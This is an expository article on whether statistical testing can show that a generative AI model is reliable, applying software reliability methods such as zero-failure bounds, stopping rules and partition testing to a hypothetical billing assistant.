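# Can testing show that a generative AI model is reliable?

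## What does it mean for testing to be sufficient?

Software reliability engineering is the study of how often programs fail in use and how to estimate this before people depend on them. Engineers developed much of it for systems whose failures can kill, such as aircraft and nuclear plants. In its core statistical method, testers run a program a limited number of times, count the failures, and infer how it will behave in service. Generative AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. It is doubtful that the method carries over to them unchanged, because they accept far more possible inputs than anyone could try and can answer the same input differently each time.

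A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. A tester who had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried about $4 \times 10^{26}$ by now. Nearly all of the possible prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but even if only one in $10^{400}$ made sense, $10^{100}$ would remain, which is still far too many to test.

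An engineer who loads a beam with one tonne and then with three can predict much about how it will behave under two, because materials mostly respond smoothly. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), this continuity is why limited testing can be compelling for physical products but rarely is for software, where a tiny change in input can make the program follow a different path.

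The outputs vary because a language model generates text one token at a time, with each token drawn at random. The network first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "Your refund will arrive within", the token "five" might get a probability of 0.4 and "three" 0.3, with the rest spread across thousands of others. A sampling program then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats with the longer text until the program draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because every later probability depends on the tokens already drawn, one unlucky early draw can change the whole answer, and the same question may get a correct reply in the morning and a wrong one in the afternoon.

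Reliability engineers needed probability long before generative AI, even for programs that contain no randomness. A conventional program that fails on some input will normally fail on it every time until someone fixes it. But as Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, the people who assess a program know neither its remaining faults nor the inputs that future users will supply, so they cannot predict when an input will trigger a fault. Conventional software can also look erratic, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the example of failures that are hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing. A language model's random sampling adds to this uncertainty.

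### From tests to a claim

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer its customers' billing questions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses this example, with invented numbers, to work through what testing would have to establish. The model reads an account summary and the company's policy documents, answers questions, and can recommend that a person take over. It cannot change the account.

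The company must first write down its requirements and count any outcome that breaks one as a failure. Zhao suggests materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, and a false report that the dispute is settled. A clumsy sentence would not count. The company then needs a unit that can succeed or fail, which reliability engineers call a demand. Here a demand is one conversation, from when a customer raises a dispute until the customer gets an answer, moves on to a human agent, gives up, or reaches a turn limit. The company must decide beforehand which of those endings are acceptable. It also needs the operational profile, which is the set of demands customers actually bring and how often each occurs.

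Testers then need a way to judge each conversation, which they call the oracle. It can be a written specification, a checking program, a human reviewer or a second language model. They draw a sample of conversations from the profile, run them on a fixed version of the assistant, and use the oracle to judge the results. The proportion of failures in the sample may by chance be lower than the true failure probability, so testers finally calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure probability that the tests have not ruled out at a chosen level of confidence.

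Zhao's company accepts the assistant only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures in billing conversations is below 2.5%. In the worked illustration, the tests give an estimated rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The company should not accept the assistant on that evidence, although the true rate may still be below 2.5%.

The quantity that the bound limits has a simple definition. For each possible demand $x$, take the frequency $P(x)$ with which it occurs in use and multiply it by the chance $f(x)$ that the system fails on it. The failure probability is the sum over all demands:

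$$p = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

Safety engineers call this the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. In the textbook version for conventional software, $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1 because the program either fails on an input or does not. For a model that samples its output, $f(x)$ can be any value from 0 to 1.

Zhao's main argument is that a model has no reliability apart from somebody's use of it, because in the formula $P(x)$ depends on the users and $f(x)$ on the system. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so it failed on 9.1% and 44.8% of the questions. A user who sends nine of the easier questions for each harder one would see a failure rate of about 12.7%. With the mix reversed, the same model would fail on about 41.2%. Users may also differ over what counts as a failure, which changes $f(x)$ too. Zhao presents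 this as a research agenda and says that nobody has validated the full method on a real service, but the dependence on use follows from the definition and needs no experiment.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

People test software for two different reasons, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion about sufficiency. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) use the term debug testing for testing that aims to find faults so that programmers can remove them. Debug testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, such as extreme values or heavy loads. In operational testing, testers give the program the same mix of inputs it will meet in service and wait for failures. Zhao, who calls this acceptance testing, compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which an instructor makes the learner repeat the hard manoeuvres,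 and acceptance testing to the driving test.

Practitioners have disagreed over whether to use debug testing or operational testing. Followers of a development method called Cleanroom largely gave up debug testing, arguing that operational testing exposes the failures that matter most in service. The testing specialist Beizer criticized Cleanroom for breeding false confidence. Frankl and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare how often a program would still fail after programmers had repaired every failure that each kind of testing exposed. Neither approach was always better. For some programs, the method that was best at exposing failures did not leave the most reliable software, because it found trivial problems that rarely arise in use. Their analysis assumes that a repeated input always gives the same result, so it does not apply directly to a language model.

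The classic evidence on how common such trivial problems are comes from Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, published in 1984. According to Zhao's summary, about a third of the faults were of a kind that appeared on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) gives the threshold as 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation and says that the data came from customers' reports between 1975 and 1980. With thousands of installations running at once, even a fault this rare appears somewhere every year or so.

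Sources differ on what share of faults are 5,000-year faults. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, puts it at more than 60%, perhaps because this figure includes faults nearly as rare. At the other extreme of frequency, Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, reports that around 2% of the faults caused most of the observed failures.

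A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years adds 0.0002 failures a year, so removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. This calculation assumes that the rates add up, and Zhao offers it only as an illustration. In practice, fixing the hundred faults may compare even less favorably, because repairs can introduce new faults. Hatton cites experiments in which one correction in seven was itself faulty. At that rate, a hundred repairs would introduce about fourteen new faults, and nobody would know in advance how often those would cause failures.

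Counts of the bugs found in testing can also mislead. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report a case study of two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost none in operation. Fenton and Neil explain that a high count is more often a sign of thorough testing than of bad code, and a low count may mean that nobody looked hard. They lacked the data on testing effort needed to settle the matter, and they did not claim that the pattern holds everywhere.

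People risk the same confusion when they treat a language model's benchmark scores or red-team reports as measures of reliability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often difficult ones, and a red team is a group of people who attack a system to provoke bad behaviour. If a red team finds 200 prompts that make the billing assistant leak account details, the company should act on that, but it has learned very little about how often an ordinary customer will see a leak. A report that finds no leaks is no better a measure of that frequency. Zhao places challenge benchmarks nearer to debug testing for this reason, but allows that a benchmark can support a reliability claim if somebody justifies the link between its tasks and real use.

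The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. Frankl and colleagues rank bugs only by how often they cause failures, but they note that their results could be applied separately to each level of severity. Zhao does something similar in the billing claim by counting only serious failures.

### Sufficient for which claim?

How much testing is enough depends on the claim it has to support. According to the National Research Council report, a system is dependable only with respect to particular stated properties, and it may be dependable even though some of its functions fail repeatedly. The required level of reliability also differs enormously between industries. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common interpretation of the rules for airliner flight controls that allows a $10^{-9}$ probability of catastrophic failure per hour, while some nuclear reactor protection systems are allowed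 a $10^{-4}$ probability of failure each time they have to act. A test campaign large enough to establish the reactor figure would do almost nothing to establish the aircraft figure.

Suppose the company claims that its assistant goes seriously wrong in under 2.5% of billing conversations, and that it never gives any user dangerous help, such as workable instructions for making a weapon. The billing claim specifies a population and a tolerable failure rate, so testers can sample billing conversations and compare the observed rate with 2.5%. It is also a modest claim, since a service with a million such conversations a day could satisfy it and still produce nearly 25,000 serious failures daily.

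Testing can refute the claim that a model never gives dangerous help by finding a single bad answer, but no number of good answers can prove it. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) state in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults. For a model that samples its output, even trying every prompt once would not be enough, because a prompt that produced a harmless refusal on one run might produce dangerous instructions on the next.

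The phrase "any user" makes the requirement harder to test, because some users will look for exactly this failure, rephrasing and retrying until they get it. Zhao points out that attackers who adapt to a system's defences need not follow the operational profile, and that a low average failure probability does not by itself establish safety or security. A random sample of ordinary conversations might include nobody who wants a weapon. Debug testing is better here because testers search for counterexamples, as an attacker would, but a search that finds none does not yield a probability. Statistical testing can apply only if somebody replaces "never" with a rate and "any user" with a described population that includes people who try to trick the model. The rate would have to be very low, since one failure in a million conversations is still an average of one failure a day for a model that has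 a million conversations a day.

### What the inference takes for granted

Even the billing claim rests on assumptions that running more tests does not check. The five most important are all harder to justify for language models.

Testers often assume that similar inputs behave alike, so that one question about a late fee can stand for all the ways of asking it. Anyone who writes a single test for each type of question relies on this assumption, though a truly random sample of real conversations can avoid it. The usual formulas for confidence bounds also treat the tests as independent, as if each conversation were a separate toss of the same coin. Zhao warns that 2,000 results can hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials if many of the conversations come from the same few customers or take place while the same document search is broken.

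The oracle, the method used to judge whether an output is correct, also has to be accurate. If reviewers miss a confident but wrong explanation of a charge, the measured failure rate will be lower than the real one.

The tests also have to resemble actual use. The National Research Council report describes guidance software that was dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, where its assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. Littlewood and Strigini observe that office software often changes how people work, so how they use the software shifts after release. A billing assistant could easily have the same effect, for instance if customers learn that they can get what they want by insisting.

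Finally, the system has to stay the same. Zhao counts the model's weights, standing instructions, sampling settings, document search and filters as part of the tested system, and a change to any of them can invalidate the test result. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry treats software as new after any edit, so testers have to start their count again from zero.

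## How much does a run of tests without failure prove?

Suppose all of these assumptions hold for the billing assistant, and it gets through every test conversation without a serious failure. This is the best possible result, but it cannot show that the failure probability is zero. It rules out the higher values, and more tests without a serious failure would rule out lower ones too.

### The zero-failure bound

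If each conversation fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent conversations all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Zhao's company set its limit at 2.5%. An assistant that fails in 2.5% of conversations has a 60% chance of passing 20 in a row, and slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 119. So if 119 conversations pass without a failure, either the true failure rate is below 2.5% or the company has seen something that happens less than one time in twenty. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is then just under 2.5%.

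For the general case, testers choose $\alpha$, the risk they will run of passing a system that is exactly at the limit (0.05 for 95% confidence), and solve

$$(1-p)^n = \alpha, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, and $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, so the bound at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. At 99% confidence it is about $4.6/n$. Doctors call the 95% bound the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster in an operation and might conclude that they never will.

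| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 299 | 459 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 46 million |
| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 461 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

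Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while each tenfold cut in the failure probability takes ten times as many. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain went through as many tests as it takes, without failure, to show a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ with 99% confidence.

The 95% describes the test. Fewer than 5% of assistants that fail in 2.5% of conversations or more would pass it. An assistant that has passed is not necessarily 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

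A million tests without a failure still leave open any failure probability up to about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. At that upper limit, a service that handles a billion messages a day would have about 3,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an exact confidence interval computed from sampled outputs has a lower end of zero until someone observes a harmful output.

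Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that refuses all of them has an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. If its true rate were one in 100, it would have had only a 0.5% chance of refusing every prompt, so the result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If its true rate were one in 10,000, it would have had a 95% chance, so the result barely helps distinguish that rate from a lower one. Kaur assumed these harm rates and did not measure them. The bound covers only prompts like those in the benchmark.

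A test that allows no failures needs the fewest conversations to support a claim, but systems that are only somewhat better than the claim requires will often fail it. Zhao's assistant had an estimated failure rate of 1.8%. If that were its true rate, it would meet the 2.5% requirement but have only about a 12% chance of completing 119 conversations without a failure. Even an assistant with a tenth of the allowed failure rate would fail the test about one time in four. Testers can reduce this risk by running more conversations and allowing a few failures.

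Combining several rule-of-three estimates also compounds the pessimism in each, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose the company looks for ten kinds of serious failure in 3,000 conversations and finds none. The bound for each kind is 0.1%, and adding the ten gives 1%. But since none of the ten occurred in those conversations, the bound for all ten together is also 0.1%.

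### After a failure

If one test fails, the calculation has to include the $n$ ways in which exactly one of $n$ tests can fail:

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = \alpha.$$

If one conversation fails, the company would need 188 conversations instead of 119 to support its 2.5% claim. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, so the failure rate could still be as high as $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ after a million tests with one failure.

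How alarming one failure should be depends on how common failures were expected to be. Kaur considers a model that has given one harmful answer to 520 prompts. If the question is whether it gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, this result favours the lower rate, since a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five. If the question is whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the same result favours the higher rate, and it does so more strongly than a clean result would have favoured the lower one.

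These formulas assume that the testers decided in advance how many tests to run and how many failures to allow. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, explain what can go wrong otherwise. Their problem came from protection software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely on at least 999 of every 1,000 occasions. The utility offered to run 5,000 simulated demands for a shutdown without a failure, and 4,603 would have been enough for 99% confidence. But a regulator will not accept software with a known fault, so any failure would end the test and require a repair. It was not obvious what test the repaired software should then have to pass.

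One proposal was to follow the nuclear industry's rule for edited software and restart the same test after a failure. This is cautious in giving no credit for the earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure. Littlewood and Wright point out that a bad system will eventually pass if testers keep repeating the same test, even if nobody repairs anything. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand has a 1% chance of handling 4,603 demands without failure, and if testers give it 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once. A company that rewrites its assistant's instructions after each failed test, and reports only the final test without failures, runs a similar risk.

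Littlewood and Wright propose that earlier demands and failures still count after the software is repaired. They start from a uniform prior, in which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the tests, and work out how many demands in total would give 99% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than $10^{-3}$. The total is 4,602 with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. (The usual confidence bounds give the same totals plus one.) If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software therefore has to handle another 5,635 without a failure, more than the 4,602 originally required. If it comes on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more are needed.

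They were not satisfied with this rule either, because it can make the second test easier than the first. They attribute this to the form of the requirement, since being 99% sure that the failure probability is below $10^{-3}$ leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, with no limit on how much higher. They prefer to ask how likely the system is to survive a stated number of future demands. For example, 4,602 demands without a failure also support a 90% chance of surviving the next 500. After one failure, the same claim needs 9,450 demands in total, and with this kind of requirement the second test is always longer than the first. All of their rules assume that a repair leaves the software no worse than it was, and they admit that they have no model for a repair that makes it much worse.

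If testers can continue after a failure until the total is large enough, without deciding anything in advance, an unreliable system is more likely to pass. Suppose they accept a system if it has no failures in 4,603 demands or, failing that, one failure in 6,636. The second chance raises the probability of passing from 1% to about 1.6% for a system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands. Each further allowance would raise it a little more. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that evaluators of AI agents who choose the number of runs or the acceptance rule after seeing results likewise have to recalculate the error rate for the whole procedure. The Bayesian calculation doesn't need this correction because its result depends only on the number of demands and failures, but testers still have to count every failure.

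### One failure in a billion hours

The last row of the table is the level set for airliner flight controls, counted per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that helps explain why the level is so strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

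In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to demonstrate such figures. A system that fails $10^{-9}$ times an hour runs for an average of $10^9$ hours, or about 114,000 years, before its first failure. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long, with no failures. Testing several copies at once shortens the test proportionally, but the hardware is expensive, and testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even 10,000 copies would need 11 years to accumulate $10^9$ hours. The same arithmetic gives very large test mileages for self-driving cars.

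Butler and Finelli found one exception, though they did not think it would help with aircraft. If a system receives an input only once a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Flight control software has to respond to new inputs at least ten times a second, so a simulation that runs in real time does not shorten testing. They also pointed out that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

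A language model comes closer to this exception than a flight controller does. Its use is naturally counted in conversations or tasks, so testers do not have to wait for hours of operation to pass. They can also run thousands of copies in parallel without building anything, but checking the results is much harder to speed up.

Engineers had hoped that reliability growth models would reduce the amount of testing. These models use the failure record of a program that programmers repair after each failure. If the failures come further apart over time, the model extends the trend to estimate the latest version's reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach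 a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, and testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the last fault. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and those that remain are harder to find and matter less. In an example Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, a growth model estimated after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing that the system would run for 289 seconds on average before failing again. By the 130th failure, the testers had spent nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that the earlier trend cannot show whether the last repair introduced a new fault, and that in safety-critical work this objection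 applies even to modest reliability targets.

Another hope was that redundancy would reduce the testing needed. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ inputs, and testers would only have to establish the one-in-a-million figure for each version. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and coincident failures were much more common than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. The same problem arises if a company multiplies the failure rates of a language model and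 a second model that checks it to estimate how often both fail.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end, by asking what a period without failure implies about the future. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour and has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. They begin with a flat prior, which treats every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After the test, the probability density for $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. For any particular rate, the chance of surviving $t$ more hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging this over the possible rates gives

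$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$ this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for a million is about one in a thousand. The result for separate demands is almost identical, so a million conversations without failure give about an even chance that the next million will also be free of failures. A service that handles a billion messages a day handles a million in less than a minute and a half.

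The answer depends on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their prior is rather unrealistic, because it treats an absurdly high failure rate as no less plausible than a low one. Another common prior for representing ignorance, proportional to $1/\lambda$, gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that when no failures have been observed, different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice, so it is better to put real information into the prior.

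Real prior information about a system helps, but most of the confidence in the conclusion then comes from that information rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who sees 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by 4.2 percentage points. Conservative Bayesian methods require less detail about the observer's prior beliefs, but they still require some.

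They suggested relying less on software, for instance by adding a separate and simpler safety system. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time, no one could assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument about 20 years after first making it and found that it still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, which made other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in $10^9$, compared with one in $10^7$ for Sizewell B.

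Littlewood and Strigini also objected to two uses of their work. Some people had cited it as proof of a fixed limit, often $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, beyond which nobody could demonstrate reliability. Littlewood and Strigini had proposed no such limit, because what testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Others had argued that, since nobody could demonstrate $10^{-9}$, regulators were right to approve aircraft software based on good engineering practice, without a reliability figure. Littlewood and Strigini replied that when there is little reason for confidence in a system, a probability calculation is useful because it makes that plain.

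### The case for modest numbers

Refusing to estimate how often software fails can also have bad effects. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), which reports research for the British Ministry of Defence, gives an example with three parts. A program and a mechanical device back each other up, so an accident happens only if both fail or if the third part fails. The device fails with probability $10^{-2}$ and the third part with probability $10^{-5}$. If analysts assume that the program almost never fails, with a probability of something like $10^{-31}$, nearly all the risk seems to come from the third part. If they can justify only $10^{-2}$ for the program, the chance that it and the device both fail is $10^{-4}$ (assuming independence), which is ten times the risk from the third part. An estimate within a factor of ten of the truth would have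 been enough to keep engineers from improving the wrong component.

Ashmore then shows that such an estimate is easy to get for some software. His team's test setup ran 320 tests per second on each processor core and spent most of that time checking the answers against an executable specification. On 32 cores, the 4.6 million tests that support a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ at 99% confidence would take less than eight minutes. A program that takes only three 8-bit integers and three yes/no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could try all of them within a day.

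These figures depend on realistic test inputs, test hardware that behaves like the real hardware, and an automatic oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. Ashmore also accepts that software whose failures are counted per hour would need 4.6 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible. His argument is largely compatible with Butler and Finelli's, because he is defending a claim of $10^{-6}$ per demand and they were attacking one of $10^{-9}$ per hour. For anyone testing a language model, the oracle is the difficult condition, because nobody has an executable specification of a good answer to a customer's question.

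### Tests that overlap

All the figures so far assume independent tests. If testers write 100 questions and collect 100 answers to each, they have 10,000 results, but the answers to one question will tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of results $n$ by a factor that depends on the cluster size $m$ and on the correlation $\rho$ between results in the same cluster. A $\rho$ of 0 means that results in a cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 means that they are always the same:

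$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 100$ and $\rho = 0.2$ the factor is 20.8, so the 10,000 results are worth about 480 independent ones. More answers to the same 100 questions would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed 500. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions would also give 10,000 results, but these would be worth about 3,600 independent ones.

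Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size of 480 into the exact formula for a confidence bound, because the correction that produces it is an approximation derived from variances. Suppose that none of the 10,000 answers is a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% if the testers treat the answers as independent, and about 0.6% if they put 480 into the rule of three. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives every question its own failure probability and yields a bound of about 0.2% for the same $\rho$. The testers cannot estimate $\rho$ from their own results, because a record without failures does not show whether failures come in groups. They have to take a value from earlier tests of a similar system or assume a high one.

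Dependence is also a problem for red teams. If an expert tries a hundred prompts on a model and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole session as a single trial. A hundred independent trials would require a hundred separate sessions, with different people or different random choices and nothing carried over between them.

Published results often omit the information readers need to make these corrections. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treated as a rate per prompt, this gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per response, because they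 receive individual responses.

### Claims about language models

The time it takes to check answers limits how low a failure rate a company can show. Suppose a person needs five minutes to review a billing conversation. Reviewing the 119 failure-free conversations that support the 2.5% claim takes about ten hours. A claim of one failure in 1,000 takes about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. One in 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, which a small team could manage, and one in a million takes 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of one person's work. When there are too many conversations for people to review, a program or another model has to judge them, and the claim then depends on how often that judge is wrong.

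A large developer can afford to test three million conversations if an automatic judge grades them. If none fails, the developer could claim, by this arithmetic alone, a failure rate below one in a million. For a service that handles a billion messages a day, that rate still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. To claim fewer than one a day at 95% confidence, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, which is as many messages as the service handles in three days.

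Comparing two models can take many more prompts than testing one. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts, provided there are no failures.

Testers can support some very low failure rates with fewer tests if they can narrow down where failures could happen. Imagine that one conversation in 10,000 contains a request for help with a weapon, and that the model never offers such help unasked. If the model refuses 3,000 independent requests of this kind, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it helps with fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Its overall rate of dangerous help is then below one in ten million conversations. Showing this by sampling from all traffic would have taken 30 million tests without a failure. The smaller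 test is enough only if the company knows how common these requests are and the 3,000 resemble the ones people really send, including reworded and repeated requests after a refusal.

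## Can one test stand for many similar inputs?

The 3,000 requests for help with a weapon were enough because the testers had sorted conversations into two groups and sampled only from the group where a failure could happen. If they also knew that the model treats every request in that group the same way, one request would be enough. People who test ordinary software routinely rely on this idea. In partition testing, they divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and run one or a few tests from each class.

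One test can stand for its whole class only if the program succeeds on every input in the class or fails on every one. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls such a class homogeneous. The condition goes back to *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975), which proved that properly structured tests can show that a program contains no errors. According to *Software Testing* (2010), a set of University of Maryland course slides, the theorem depends on two properties of the rule by which testers choose inputs. Every set of tests that satisfies the rule must give the same result, and at least one such set must be able to reveal each error in the program. If both hold, any one set is as good as all of them. The slides also state that no computable rule has both properties.

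The theorem is compatible with Bertolino and Strigini's point that only exhaustive testing can prove a program free of faults, because Goodenough and Gerhart's tests prove something only when someone has shown by other means that the rule for choosing them is good.

### Classes in ordinary software

Testers usually get their classes from the specification. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) uses the example of a program that sorts a list. A tester might make separate classes for empty lists, lists with one element, lists with 2 to 100 elements, and longer lists. Someone who groups 2 to 100 together believes that a list of 7 tests the program about as well as a list of 70. A tester who knows that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 would add a boundary there, because the program might handle a list of exactly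 256 elements differently from slightly shorter or longer ones.

A program's code can support or refute the belief that one test stands for many similar inputs. Hamlet and Taylor discuss a standard exercise in which a program reads the lengths of a triangle's three sides and names its type. The specification gives one class of inputs for each type. If the programmer mistakenly compares only the first two sides before printing "equilateral", the program correctly calls 5, 5, 5 equilateral and 3, 5, 5 isosceles, but it also calls 5, 5, 3 equilateral. The isosceles class then contains both successes and failures, so whether one test exposes the fault depends on which triangle the tester picks. Reading the code reveals that 5, 5, 5 and 5, 5, 3 follow the same path, although the specification puts them in different classes. If testers sort triangles by both specification and path, the isosceles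 triangles that take the equilateral path form their own class, and any one of them exposes the fault.

Hamlet and Taylor prove a general version of this. If testers group inputs by both the output the specification requires and the output the program gives, one test from each group settles whether the program is correct. But to group inputs this way, testers must already know whether the two outputs ever differ, which makes the tests unnecessary. Grouping by path takes less knowledge but gives a weaker guarantee. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example why running every path is usually not enough. The sorting program illustrates this, since lists of 255 and 256 elements might follow the same path and only one of them be sorted correctly.

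### How much do imperfect classes help?

Real classes are nearly always mixed, so testers have to sample within them, and opinions have differed sharply on whether dividing the inputs still helps. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two books of the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method there is, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos simulated programs with 25 classes of inputs, where each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs and a 98% chance of failing on fewer than 5% of them. They compared one test from each class with 25 tests drawn at random from all the inputs. Testing one input from each class was only slightly better at finding a failure, and 32 random tests would have matched it.

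Hamlet and Taylor, who report that figure, found the result so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation with other failure rates, numbers of classes and numbers of tests. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They then built models in which random tests seldom reached the classes with high failure rates, and here partition testing could be clearly more effective. Making the classes more homogeneous had surprisingly little effect. Partition testing did better when a few classes had failure rates far above the average and were tested more heavily than they would be in a random sample.

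Suppose 90% of the billing assistant's conversations concern late fees and 10% concern refunds, and that it fails in 1% of conversations overall. The company can run only 100 tests. The table shows the chance that at least one of them fails.

| Choice of the 100 tests | All failures in refund conversations (10% of these fail) | All failures in fee conversations (1.1% of these fail) |
|---|---|---|
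| At random from all conversations | 63% | 63% |
| 50 from each class | 99% | 43% |
| 90 about fees, 10 about refunds | 65% | 63% |

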